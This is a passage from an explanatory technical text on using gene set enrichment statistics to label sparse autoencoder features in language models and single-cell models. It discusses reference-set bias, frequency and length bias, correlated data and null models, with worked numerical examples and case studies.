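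Most features have a roughly bell-shaped distribution of logit weights, with a few outliers that often share a theme. Others have a skewed distribution, with a long tail on one side. Features with a long tail of promoted tokens often promote a recognisable class, such as digits or one form of verb. Bloom and Lin kept the 5,000 features with the highest skewness to make the plots manageable. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) reports that the layer 6 autoencoder from the same collection has 24,576 features. If layer 8 has as many, Bloom and Lin kept about a fifth of them. Their selection favours features likely to score well, so the proportion of high scores among them is weak evidence about the rest. It also excludes features that mainly suppress tokens, because their skewness is negative.

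The concept sets came from three sources that required little work.

| Source | Concept set | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Starts with a space | 33,135 |
| | Starts with a capital letter | 16,777 |
| | All capital letters | 2,775 |
| | All digits | 1,691 |
| | Punctuation | 529 |
| Part-of-speech tagger | Past participles | 2,007 |
| | Verbs in -ing | 1,873 |
| | Base forms of verbs | 413 |
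| | Past-tense verbs | 216 |
| Lists of American first names | Most common boys' names | 300 names |
| | Most common girls' names | 300 names |

The tagger came from NLTK, a language-processing toolkit. It was designed for words in sentences, and Bloom and Lin warn that it makes many mistakes on isolated tokens.

### What the high scores turned out to mean

Some features shift a large part of the vocabulary by a small amount, which a list of the top ten tokens cannot show. Feature 4467 is one example, and its purpose was not obvious from the usual summary of its top tokens and texts. When Bloom and Lin plotted its logit weights separately for tokens with and without an initial space, they found that the feature promotes tokens without one.

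The full ranking can also correct a label that is too narrow. The top tokens of feature 89 suggested that it promotes pairs of capital letters after a space. Its high score for the all-capitals set suggested a broader class, as did the plot of its logit weights. Bloom and Lin then looked at the texts on which the feature fires and found that it improved the model's predictions of capitalised tokens in general, including those longer than two letters. This supports the broader label with evidence from outside the ranking.

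The highest score was for feature 5382 and the set of verbs ending in -ing. The feature's ten most promoted tokens were all such verbs. Some members of the set had very low logit weights, but these were words like "Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the tagger had wrongly classified as verbs. The feature distinguished verbs from other words better than the concept set did, but an automatic procedure would have counted the tagger's errors against the feature.

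Feature 18006 scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles. The two sets overlap because English often uses one form for both, as in "she walked" and "she has walked", and a token out of context doesn't show which is meant. The feature seems to promote past forms in general. To find out whether it prefers one kind, a researcher would have to look at verbs whose two forms differ, such as "began" and "begun". Bloom and Lin suggested this check but did not carry it out.

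The two sets of first names gave the most misleading result. Bloom and Lin concluded that feature 2896 has to do with gender and is not a name feature, although it scored highly for boys' names and not for girls' names. The common boys' names were not its most promoted tokens. It also promoted titles such as "Mr" and less common male names, and the ten tokens it suppressed most were strongly female. It often fired on punctuation after "he" or "his". The running sum was high because boys' names as a group ranked above most of the vocabulary, which can happen even when other tokens rank highest.

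Feature 18206, which scored highly for girls' names, was closer to its label. It also promoted "Nicole", "Louise" and "Lynn", girls' names that were missing from the list of 300, so a longer list would probably have raised the score.

### Scores without p-values

Bloom and Lin computed no p-values or false discovery rates. They acknowledge that a p-value would require the distribution of scores under a null hypothesis, but they considered that much rigour inappropriate at such an early stage. They skipped the false discovery rate for lack of time, and recommend it for any use at scale. They also set no threshold for a high score, because they wanted to understand the results better first, and labelled only the top three features for each set. They thought the mislabelled tokens and overlapping sets deserved attention before anyone worked hard on getting very significant results.

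This is a reasonable way to look for candidates, but it makes scores for different sets hard to compare. Bloom and Lin noticed that some sets scored higher than others across the board. Part of this would happen by chance. With equal steps and independent items, the average score of a random set, ignoring its sign, is approximately

$$\frac{0.87}{\sqrt{K(N-K)/N}}$$

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a random set of 216 tokens, the size of the past-tense set, has an average score of about 0.059. For a random set of 33,135 tokens, the size of the initial-space set, the average is about 0.008. A score of 0.05 would therefore be unremarkable for the past-tense set but six times the chance average for the initial-space set. The normalisation in gene set enrichment analysis removes this difference in chance averages. Set size can't fully explain the top scores, though, because base forms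 of verbs had lower top scores than other verb sets, including the smaller past-tense set.

The plots may also make the results look more certain than they are. They imitate the Manhattan plots of genetics, where a point's height is the negative logarithm of a p-value, so the most significant results are at the top. Bloom and Lin describe the height as the negative logarithm of the enrichment score, which is probably a mistake because it would put the weakest scores at the top. They also call the high points statistically significant, although they ran no significance test.

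### What activates a feature and what it promotes

Token set enrichment analysis ranks tokens by how strongly a feature promotes them. A researcher could instead rank tokens by how strongly they activate the feature, which can lead to a different label. For feature 2896, ranking by activation would favour punctuation, while ranking by promotion favours male titles and names. Both rankings describe the feature correctly, because it activates on punctuation after "he" or "his" and raises the probability of more words about men.

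An input-side ranking of single tokens works only if the feature responds to single tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 76% of features do in the layer 8 autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, while the other 24% need more context. Some of those don't respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these tend to have more interesting meanings. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that between 30% and 78% of candidate features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, got more than half of their total activation from their top 30 tokens, ranked by mean activation. For the other candidates, a token ranking would miss most of what activates them, so the ranking would have to use whole passages.

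The running sum also works poorly on sparse activations. Suppose a feature fires on 50 of 50,000 tokens. It fires most strongly on "March" but not at all on the other 39 month tokens. With weighted steps, month tokens with zero activation add nothing, so "March" alone takes the running total to 1, the highest possible score. With equal steps, the score would depend on how the software orders the 49,950 tokens tied at zero. Logit weights avoid both problems because nearly every token has its own positive or negative value.

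Output-side rankings have a different weakness, because they can be computed even for features that don't affect the output directly. Liu and Deng (2026), in *Beyond Activation Patterns*, found that only about a quarter of features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 directly predict output tokens. Other features may act mainly through later layers, which the logit weights ignore. GPT-2 also uses the same vectors $u_t$ to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, so a feature that only registers a girl's name in the text could appear to promote girls' names. This may be true of feature 18206. It often fires on female names, and most strongly on the second piece of a name that the model splits in two, such as "ole" in "Carole", but not on "ole" by itself. Bloom and Lin could not tell what the feature does with this information.

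Few published studies of language models have used token set enrichment since, although SAELens, a widely used software library, includes code for it. More often, researchers rank the tokens without running an enrichment test. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) cites Bloom and Lin for the multiplication by the output vectors, then lists the ten tokens that each feature promotes most. The paper reports that these tokens are generic or from several languages in shallow layers, and increasingly from one language in deeper layers. A rank-based test could check this claim, using the vocabulary of each language as a concept set.

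Other studies use the text that activates a feature, either alone or together with the tokens the feature boosts. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* collects the tokens that most often occur near a feature's strong activations and turns them into a graph. It labels each token by its frequency instead of its identity, so the graph can't be matched against concept sets. EleutherAI, a research organisation, experimented with giving a labelling model both the tokens that a feature boosts and the texts that activate it, but without a fixed list of concepts to test.

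### Ranking genes by their influence on a feature

For single-cell models, the Gene Ontology already provides a catalogue of gene sets, so the difficulty is ranking the genes. Comparing gene activity between cells that activate a feature and cells that don't can give a misleading ranking, because cells differ in many genes at once. If a feature responded to a single gene active mainly in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, every gene typical of neutrophils would rank highly.

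Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, rank genes by their influence on the feature instead. They start with a cell $x$ that strongly activates feature $i$. They then find a counterfactual cell $c$, which is the cell closest to $x$ in the model's activation space among those that don't activate the feature. For each gene $l$, they replace its value in $x$ with its value in $c$, run the model again and record the drop in activation:

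$$a_l = f_i(x) - f_i\left(x^{\,l \leftarrow c}\right)$$

They average this attribution score over the ten cells that activate the feature most and three counterfactuals for each. A gene that differs between the cells but does not affect the feature scores zero. They then apply gene set enrichment analysis to the ranking, using biological processes from the Gene Ontology as the concept sets. This version of the analysis starts from a finished ranking, so it shuffles genes to estimate how much enrichment would occur by chance. Subramanian and colleagues warn that shuffling genes can produce false positives.

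To compare the two rankings, Claye and colleagues replaced genes cumulatively from the top of each and measured how quickly the feature's activation fell. It fell faster with the attribution ranking in both scGPT and scVI, a smaller single-cell model. This is expected, since the attribution scores come from the same kind of replacement, but it confirms that expression differences are a poor guide to what drives a feature. Attribution can also miss important genes because it changes only one at a time. If either of two genes were enough to activate the feature, replacing just one would have no effect, so both would score zero.

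The group kept the highest-scoring process for each feature and called the annotation weak if its p-value was below 0.005 and strong if it was below 0.00005. More features than neurons matched a process. An immunologist also labelled a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which, and found the features easier to interpret than the neurons. But nearly half of the features had no interpretation from either the expert or the enrichment test.

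When the expert and the test both labeled a feature, their labels could differ considerably in detail. For one scGPT feature, the expert wrote "terminal differentiation of keratinized squamous epithelia" and the test returned keratinocyte differentiation, which is nearly the same thing. But for one scVI feature, the expert identified plasmacytoid dendritic cells, a specific type of immune cell, and the test returned only "positive regulation of immune response".

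Another concern is that the sets are small. Subramanian's group tested only sets with at least 15 genes, to concentrate on robust signals. A Gene Ontology process has on average 3.6 genes among the 1,200 that scGPT takes as input, and 9.1 among scVI's 8,000. With so few genes in a set, one or two influential ones can determine the score. By Claye and colleagues' count, 270 of scGPT's input genes and 5,113 of scVI's also belong to no process. Such a gene always counts as a miss in the running sum, even if it influences the feature more than any other gene.

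## The reference set: which items could have been on the list

In most of the examples so far, the reference set has been the whole vocabulary or the whole genome. Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2020), in *Gene Set Analysis*, define it as the genes under study, but this leaves open which genes to include. A gene that the experiment couldn't have detected could not have been on the list, nor could a token that never occurs in the text sample. Counting such items can make the concept look rarer than it is among the real candidates, so that an ordinary overlap looks surprising.

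In the month example, three of a feature's top 20 tokens were month names, and the reference set was a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Suppose the top-20 lists of all the features in the SAE together contain only 800 different tokens, including all 40 month-name tokens. The other 49,200 tokens had no realistic chance of appearing.

| Tokens in the reference set | Months among them | Expected months in a list of 20 | p-value for three or more |
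|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 40 | 0.016 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 5,000 | 40 | 0.16 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 800 | 40 | 1 | 0.07 |

With 800 tokens, the result is no longer significant. The fold enrichment falls from 187.5 to 3 and the odds ratio from 238 to 3.5. Precision and recall stay at 15% and 7.5%, because they don't depend on the tokens that are in neither the list nor the concept.

Shrinking the reference set changes the result only if the concept becomes more or less common among the items that remain. If the researcher dropped half the vocabulary at random, about half the months would go too, and the expected overlap would still be 0.016.

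### Lists that describe the tissue

A liver cell uses only some of its genes, so any list of genes measured in liver is rich in liver functions regardless of the experiment's result. Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher (2015) call this biological bias in *Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data*. They describe two more sources of error. First, measuring technologies cover some functions better than others. For example, the full set of genes on one widely used gene chip is enriched for genes linked to acetylation (a chemical modification of proteins), with a p-value below $7 \times 10^{-51}$. Second, some genes that a technology does cover never show a change in signal.

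One of their two cases is a study of muscle before and after bed rest. The researchers ran about 40,000 t-tests without correcting for multiple testing, then tested the resulting gene list against a commercial database's standard reference set. The list was enriched for metabolism and protein pathways already known to change in disused muscle, and the researchers took this as evidence that the list was sound. But with a cut-off of 0.05, that many tests would produce about 2,000 false positives even if bed rest changed nothing. Those false positives would mostly be genes active in muscle, so they too would look enriched for muscle functions.

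In the other case, a study of obesity and ageing in the liver, researchers found 657 genes whose activity was correlated with chemical changes to the DNA. The functions enriched among these genes were central to their biological account. Timmons and colleagues object that any list of genes active in liver would show the same functions when compared with the genome. They give no corrected p-values for either study, so the size of the error is unknown. They report that in their own work, a proper reference set usually weakens or removes the significant terms.

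Simillion, Liechti and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding the pitfalls of gene set enrichment analysis with SetRank*, measured this effect, which they call sample source bias. They analysed a comparison of brain tumours with healthy brain tissue three times, changing the reference set each time. With every gene on the chip in the reference set, four of the top ten terms were specific to the brain, such as "regulation of synaptic transmission". When they removed the genes that were not active in the samples, only one of the top ten was. When they instead removed the same number of genes at random, four were, so the smaller size of the reference set alone did not explain the drop.

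Removing the inactive genes lowered the total significance of brain terms across nine brain datasets (p = 0.02). Removing genes at random made no significant difference (p = 0.10), but nine datasets are too few to rule one out, and the group did not compare the two kinds of removal directly. The choice of reference set also made no significant difference when the group tested sets of disease genes instead of general biological processes. This is expected, because sample source bias can only affect concepts that are unusually common in the sample.

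### How often published analyses get it wrong

Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, checked how common these mistakes are. They randomly sampled 200 of the 2,941 open-access articles from 2019 with keywords such as "enrichment analysis" and excluded 14 that reported no enrichment results. The remaining 186 articles contained 235 analyses, of which 197 were overrepresentation tests. Only eight of the 197 described an appropriate reference set. They report that 95% of overrepresentation tests either used an unsuitable reference set or did not describe it, so some of these tests may have been done correctly but reported badly. They also found that 43% of analyses did not correct for the number of tests. In a larger sample of 1,630 analyses, they found no clear link between the quality of an analysis and the journal's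 rank or the article's citations.

The group then reanalysed seven experiments that used RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity by counting short RNA fragments from each gene. One experiment detected only 15,635 of 39,297 known genes. Using all known genes as the reference set instead of the detected ones changed most of the results. On average, only 44% of the terms significant under either choice were significant under both. Leaving out the correction for multiple tests changed the results less.

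A reference set can also be too small. *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* (Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora, 2024) reports that many programs delete every gene without an annotation in the chosen catalogue, even if the user supplies a correct reference set. This makes concepts look more common than they are and hides real enrichment. In one dataset, restoring the deleted genes raised the number of significant Gene Ontology terms from 8 to 54. The effect was much smaller in simulations where the right answer was known, with average recall rising by 2.9% and precision falling by 1.3%. Nine of the 15 tools examined delete unannotated genes, at least by default, and none requires the user to supply a reference set.

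Whether an unannotated item belongs in the reference set depends on why it has no annotation. If a language model grades passages for the presence of a concept, the set includes passages it graded as lacking the concept but excludes those it never graded, because they might contain it.

### Long genes and unequal chances

Even among detected genes, some are more likely than others to reach the list. In RNA sequencing, a long gene produces more reads than a short one with the same activity. More reads give the test more power, so long genes are more often declared changed. The hypergeometric calculation assumes that every gene has the same chance of reaching the list, so it favours concept sets that contain many long genes.

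*Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq* (Young et al., 2010) introduced a correction called GOseq. It fits a smooth curve to the share of genes at each length that are on the list of changed genes. The curve gives each gene a weight, its estimated chance of being on the list given only its length. GOseq then draws random lists the same size as the real one, picking genes in proportion to their weights, and counts how many genes in each list belong to the concept. The p-value is the share of random lists that contain at least as many of the concept's genes as the real list does.

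Because so many random draws take a long time, GOseq also offers an approximation, the Wallenius distribution. This extends the hypergeometric distribution to the case where concept items and other items have different chances of selection, with the ratio

$$\omega = \frac{\text{mean weight of the items in the concept set}}{\text{mean weight of all other items}}$$

If $\omega$ is 1, this is the ordinary test. Cutting the vocabulary to 800 tokens is a crude version of the same idea that gives those tokens a weight of 1 and all others 0. For the months, $\omega$ would be about 66.

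Young and colleagues tried GOseq on prostate cancer cells treated with a male hormone. It replaced about 20% of the categories found by the standard test with others. "Translational elongation", a category of very short genes, rose from 92nd to 8th, while "ATP binding", whose genes are longer than average, fell from 12th to 113th. To check whether the new ranking was better, they used liver and kidney samples measured both by sequencing and on gene chips, which don't favour long genes. GOseq's results agreed with the chips more often than the standard test's did, but the evidence for the difference was modest (p = 0.067).

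Mi, Di and colleagues (2012), in *Length Bias Correction in Gene Ontology Enrichment Analysis Using Logistic Regression*, adjust for length by including it as a variable in a regression. This avoids resampling and can handle several such variables at once. Newer software for estimating gene activity also reduces the bias, according to the review *Functional Enrichment Analysis of Regulatory Elements*. Unequal detection is still a problem for single-cell data. Single-cell methods capture only a fraction of the active genes, mainly the most abundant ones, as Stokes, Cen and colleagues (2023) note in *Transcriptomics for Clinical and Experimental Biology Research*. This imbalance carries over to a model trained on such data and to the gene lists of its features.

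### What brings a token to the top

Tokens differ in frequency much as genes differ in length. Suppose a researcher ranks tokens by the highest activation each one reaches in a text sample. Suppose also that the feature responds to the topic of a passage, whatever the token, so every token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a very high activation each time it occurs. A token that occurs ten times then has a 0.1% chance of at least one such activation, while a token that occurs 10,000 times has a 63% chance. Common words would fill the top of the ranking, and the feature would look enriched for pronouns or prepositions.

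Ranking by average activation removes this advantage, but the averages of rare tokens are noisy, so rare tokens can reach the top by luck. Another option is to count positions in the text instead of distinct tokens, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* does. That paper also requires each token to occur at least 60 times. Tokens below this minimum can't be on the list, so they shouldn't be in the reference set either.

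Frequency also affects which features an SAE learns. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that SAEs reconstruct common sequences of tokens more accurately, and with fewer active features, than rare ones. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* divides the features in the first layer of GPT-2 Small into those that respond to a single word and all others, and compares the frequency ranks of their top tokens.

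| Frequency rank of the top token | Single-word features | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000th | 5.7% | 20.4% |
| 1,000th to 10,000th | 66.5% | 26.7% |
| Below 10,000th | 27.8% | 52.9% |

Tokens in the middle band make up only about 18% of the vocabulary. A researcher who pooled the top tokens of all single-word features and tested them against the whole vocabulary would therefore find enrichment for any concept whose words are moderately common. Assuming that a token's chance of being on the list is proportional to its frequency would not be enough, because the study rejected both that model and a uniform one. The researcher would have to estimate the relation between frequency and chance from the data, as GOseq does for gene length.

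The choice of text sample matters as much as the choice of tokens. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For one neuron, the top sentences in one dataset suggested a pattern involving song titles, but the top sentences among 58,645 from Wikipedia had nothing to do with song titles. Many neurons showed consistent, interpretable patterns within each dataset, but the patterns differed between datasets. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) gives an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. The BERT study attributes this partly to each common dataset covering only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. An enrichment test could therefore give a highly significant result on one dataset and still produce a label that fails on another.

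SAE features show similar differences. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, features from the same model and layer generally depended less on a few top tokens in one collection of reasoning texts than in another. Some features don't fire at all in a given dataset, so *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which compares labels from four datasets, restricts one experiment to features that fire in all four. This makes the comparison fair but probably favours features with general meanings over specialised ones.

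The SAE's training data can produce sample source bias in its original form. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* trained some of its SAEs only on K562, a leukaemia cell line, and others on an equal mix of K562 and cells from many human tissues. An SAE trained on K562 alone can learn only from the genes those cells use. If its features' top genes were compared with the whole genome, they would tend to look enriched for whatever leukaemia cells do.

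### Building a matched reference set

For a feature in a language model, a researcher can begin by listing the properties that affect an item's chance of reaching the top of the list but aren't part of the concept. Obvious candidates are token frequency, position in the text and type of document. Position matters because many language models have unusually large activations at the first token of a text. If a feature responds to these activations, its top items will mostly be capitalised words, since most texts begin with one.

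The next step is to sort all items into groups that are alike in these properties, and to compare each top item only with others in its group. If group $s$ contains $N_s$ items, of which $K_s$ belong to the concept and $n_s$ are on the feature's list, the expected overlap is

$$E = \sum_s \frac{n_s K_s}{N_s}$$

Suppose a feature's top 200 positions include 20 month names, or 10%, while month names make up 0.1% of the whole text sample. The fold enrichment is 100. Suppose also that 160 of the 200 positions are among the first ten tokens of news articles, which often open with a place and a date. Month names make up 10% of all tokens there and 0.1% in the rest of the sample. Given where the 200 positions fall, the expected overlap is $160 \times 0.1 + 40 \times 0.001$, or about 16. The fold enrichment falls to 1.25, and the p-value is about 0.18 if positions are independent. The feature probably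 responds to the openings of news articles, where month names are common.

A stricter form of matching uses near misses, which are items that resemble the top items but don't activate the feature. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well for it, although the feature doesn't fire on most uses of the word. Texts that contain "stop" without activating the feature would reveal the error, but a random sample would include few of them.

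Two recent methods find near misses automatically. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each label on up to 50 random texts where the feature is inactive, and separately on up to 50 texts where the feature is inactive but one with a similar direction fires. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) finds the features that most often fire on the same texts as the one under study. A language model then reads the label and rates pairs of texts, one for the feature and one for its lookalike. The score is the share of pairs in which the feature's own text gets the higher rating. Such tests are needed because one existing set of labels calls 101 different features "plural nouns", and every one of those features could pass a test against random text.

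### Matching away the concept

Matching too closely can also hide a true label. If each of the 101 features responds to different plural nouns, the texts of its lookalikes are full of plural nouns too. No feature in the group is then enriched for plural nouns compared with those texts, even though each responds only to plural nouns. The label is true of every feature but doesn't distinguish one from another, and only a comparison with random text would show that it is true.

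Matching on one more property could also reverse the conclusion in the month-name example. Suppose a different feature really responds to months, and the researcher matches on whether the next token is a number. In the opening of a news article, a word followed by a number is usually a month, so nearly all the comparison items would be months, and a perfect month feature would show no enrichment. Matching on the token itself would guarantee this result for any concept defined by a list of words.

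Frequency is a harder case because it is part of what defines some concepts. The single-word features for function words, such as "the" and "of", mostly concern tokens ranked about 50th to 500th in GPT-2's frequency ranking, where function words are very common. A reference set matched closely on frequency would therefore contain mostly other function words and hide a real function-word feature. The same matching would be harmless for a concept such as month names, whose words have nothing in common with other words of the same frequency.

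Young and colleagues faced this choice with GOseq, which can correct for a gene's total number of reads instead of its length. The number of reads also depends on how active the gene is, which may be part of the biology being studied. On the prostate cancer data, this stronger correction replaced more than half of the significant categories. "Nucleus" fell from 3rd place to 4,303rd, and "extracellular region" rose from 4,310th to 4th. Young and colleagues think the new list fits the known effects of the hormone better, but they recommend always correcting for length, and correcting for reads only if the research question calls for it. They also warn that GOseq would remove a real biological trend in gene length along with the technical one.

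Since no single reference set is right for every question, it makes sense to report the result under several. If an enrichment appears against random text but disappears after matching on document type, the researcher knows where to look next, for example at months in novels. *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis* accepts the whole genome as a reference set when no better one can be defined, as with lists that combine several tissues, but says researchers must always state which set they used.

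*A gene set collection of human RBP target genes* includes such a check. It uses three set-ups to test a list of genes whose RNA is bound by the protein PUM2, and the known PUM2 targets come first in all three. But the alternatives were not very different from the original. Restricting the reference set to genes active in the relevant cells removed only four of the 198 matching genes, so the top result was unlikely to change.

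## What chance would produce: dependent data, random directions and untrained models

Even with the right reference set, an overlap test assumes that the items on a list are drawn independently, which is seldom true of real data. The expression of genes that work together tends to rise and fall together, and a word that occurs once in a document will probably occur there again. This dependence makes large overlaps more common by chance than the hypergeometric formula predicts. The remedy is a better null model, the process used to represent chance. Researchers can choose from several null models, which test different hypotheses.

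### Competitive and self-contained null hypotheses

Maleki and colleagues, following Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), sort gene set tests by their null hypothesis. Under a competitive null hypothesis, the genes in a set are no more associated with the condition under study than the other genes are. Under a self-contained null hypothesis, no gene in the set is associated with the condition, and the genes outside the set don't matter.

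Suppose a drug changes the activity of half of all genes, spread evenly across all functions. The self-contained null is then false for practically every set, since each one contains changed genes, but the competitive null is true for all of them, because changed genes are no more common in any set than outside it. A self-contained test can also reject too readily for a biologist's purposes, because one strongly changed gene may be enough to make every set that contains it significant, and many genes belong to dozens of sets.

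The two hypotheses are usually tested with different simulations of chance. For a competitive test, the researcher draws random sets of genes and counts how many score at least as high as the real set. The overlap test replaces these random draws with a formula. For a self-contained test, the researcher shuffles the sample labels, such as "patient" and "healthy". Gene set enrichment analysis is a hybrid, because its running sum compares the set with the other genes but its standard p-value comes from shuffling the sample labels.

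The competitive comparison tests whether a feature promotes month tokens more than it promotes other tokens, while the self-contained comparison tests whether it promotes month tokens more than a meaningless feature would.

### How correlation makes p-values too small

Drawing genes at random breaks up the correlations within a set. Suppose a set has $m$ genes, and consider many repetitions of an experiment in which nothing real is going on. Each gene's score has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two scores have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum consists of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the average score:

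$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The first part is the variance for independent genes. The part in brackets is the variance inflation factor. Wu and Smyth's camera method estimates this factor to account for correlation between genes in a competitive test.

With 100 genes and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so the true standard error is 2.4 times as large as the one that assumes independence. An average score that seems to be 4 standard errors above expectation, with a p-value of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, is really 1.6 standard errors above it, with a p-value of about 0.05. About 25% of such sets with no real association would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. Nobody would notice a correlation of 0.05 in a plot of two genes, but its effect adds up over the 4,950 pairs that 100 genes form. At the same correlation, the factor grows with the size of the set,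 from 1.45 for 10 genes to almost 26 for 500.

Maleki and colleagues describe a comparison of gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA) with a simpler method that ignores correlations between genes. On a pancreas dataset, the simpler method reported 42% of gene sets as significant, almost five times as many as GSEA. On 1,000 datasets with shuffled sample labels, where almost nothing should be significant, GSEA reported almost no gene sets, but the simpler method still reported many.

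Shuffling sample labels requires many samples. An experiment with three patients and three healthy people allows only 20 ways to assign the labels, so its p-value can't be lower than 0.05. Many biologists with small experiments therefore draw random genes instead.

### Ten thousand random maps of the brain

In *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021) measured how much harm this does in one field. The studies they examined start with a map of a property across the brain, such as the density of one cell type in each area. They score every gene by the correlation between its activity and the map, average the scores within each Gene Ontology category, and compare that average with those of random sets of genes. Fulcher's group had noticed that very different maps kept producing the same categories. In a survey of 60 human and 16 mouse analyses,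 the most common category was "chemical synaptic transmission", which was significant in 19.

To find out what chance would produce, they made 10,000 maps by giving each brain area a random number. They ran the standard analysis on every map, with a false discovery rate of 5%, and recorded how often each category was significant. They repeated this with smooth random maps, in which neighbouring areas have similar values, as in most real maps. For a baseline, they also shuffled each gene's values separately, which removes the correlations between genes.

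| Gene data | Maps | Average false positive rate (mouse / human) | Highest rate for any category (mouse / human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gene shuffled separately | Random | 0.002% / 0.002% | 0.03% / 0.03% |
| Real | Random | 1.5% / 1.0% | 23% / 25% |
| Real | Random and smooth | 2.8% / 2.2% | 37% / 36% |

With real gene data, the average rate rose 875-fold in mice and 582-fold in humans. These ratios are so large partly because the baseline rate was nearly zero. Still, at a rate of 1.5%, a catalogue of 1,000 categories would produce an average of 15 false categories per map.

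The false positives also fall on categories related to brain function, which researchers have little reason to doubt in a study of the brain. "Regulation of synaptic plasticity" was significant for 23% of the random maps in mice, and "learning" for 20%. The genes in such categories have similar patterns of activity across the brain, so a map that happens to resemble the pattern of one gene will resemble those of most of the others. When Fulcher's group compared two categories of equal size, the false positive rate was 0.07% for "zymogen activation", whose genes vary fairly independently, and 13% for "regulation of dendritic spine morphogenesis", whose genes vary together.

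Categories with higher false positive rates were more likely to appear in published results. This is consistent with some of those results being false but doesn't prove it, because functions like synaptic transmission may really be related to many properties of the brain.

Two smooth maps are more likely than two irregular ones to match by chance, especially if their values change over similar distances. Compared with irregular maps, smooth maps lowered the false positive rate for most categories but raised it so much for some that the average roughly doubled.

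To fix this, Fulcher and colleagues propose comparing a category's score on the real map with its scores on thousands of random maps. The category keeps the same genes throughout, so the correlations between them affect both the real and the random scores. The random maps can match the real map's smoothness or preserve large divisions, such as the one between the cortex and the rest of the brain. The null distribution for a category takes a lot of computation, but researchers can then reuse it for any new map that doesn't need specially matched random maps.

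Of 14 real maps, nine had significant categories under a null model of random genes, one under random maps, and none under smooth random maps. For "aerobic respiration" and the density of oligodendrocytes, a type of support cell, the p-value before correction for multiple tests rose from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ with random genes to 0.01 with random maps and 0.06 with smooth random maps. Some of the lost results may have been real, because the mouse cortex was divided into only 38 areas, which leaves a strict test with little power.

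Neither null is always stricter than the other. Only one map, the density of inhibitory cells in the mouse cortex, still had significant categories when tested against random maps. It had 149, compared with 8 when tested against random genes. The density follows a gradient that much of the genome also follows, so many categories match it better than they match a random map, but few match it better than random genes do.

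### Four null models for a feature

A researcher can randomise the data, the feature, the SAE or the language model, and each choice tests a different explanation of an enrichment.

| What the researcher randomises | Question |
|---|---|
| The pairing of activations with concept labels | Is the feature's activity related to the concept at all? |
| The feature's direction | Is the relation stronger than for an arbitrary direction in the same model? |
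| Part or all of the SAE | Did training the SAE contribute to the relation? |
| The weights of the language model on which the SAE is trained | Did the language model's training contribute to it? |

### Shuffling labels by document

For the first null model, which seems the simplest, shuffling the labels of individual tokens would repeat the mistake of shuffling genes, because it treats related observations as independent. If one token in a document belongs to a medical concept, others nearby probably do too, and a feature that fires once in a document often fires many times. An article about Portugal may contain "Lisbon" forty times, but forty occurrences in one article are little more evidence than one that a feature responds to capital cities.

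The variance inflation factor measures how much the dependence between tokens increases the variance. In the earlier example of 1,200 concept tokens among 100,000 active ones, the excess over chance was 6.4 standard deviations. Suppose the active tokens come from 500 documents, 200 from each, and concept membership has a correlation of 0.1 between active tokens in the same document. The factor is then $1 + 199 \times 0.1 = 20.9$, which makes the standard deviation 4.6 times as large. The same excess is now only 1.4 standard deviations, with a p-value of about 0.08.

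Shuffling whole documents accounts for this dependence without an estimate of the correlation. If the concept is a property of the document, such as its language, each document keeps all its activations and receives the label of another document. If the concept is a property of single tokens, such as being a month name, the researcher cuts the documents to equal length and pairs each document's activations with another document's sequence of labels. The shuffle keeps runs of activity and runs of labels intact and breaks only the link between them. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an overlap at least as large as the real one.

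Aligning the sequences at the first token also preserves effects of position. For example, the feature from the previous section fires on the openings of news articles, where month names are common. If the researcher shuffles label sequences among news articles, the month labels stay near the start and still overlap heavily with the feature's activations, so the researcher doesn't mistake it for a month feature.

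The amount of evidence now depends on the number of documents. If four of eight documents are medical, there are 70 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.014 even if the documents contain a million tokens.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used a permutation test to compare feature activations between introspective and practical answers. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, 20 introspective prompts such as "what fascinates you?" and 20 practical ones on topics like recipes and car repair, and sampled 100 answers to each. They compared 1,633 introspective answers that used words such as "philosophy" or "reality" with 1,994 practical answers. For each of about 32,000 features, they averaged the activations over each answer and took the difference between the two groups. The largest difference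 was 31.55. They then reassigned the answers to the two groups at random 200 times. The largest difference averaged 1.43 across these shuffles and never reached 31.55, so the p-value is below 0.005. Because each shuffle also takes the largest difference among all features, the test accounts for the number of features tried.

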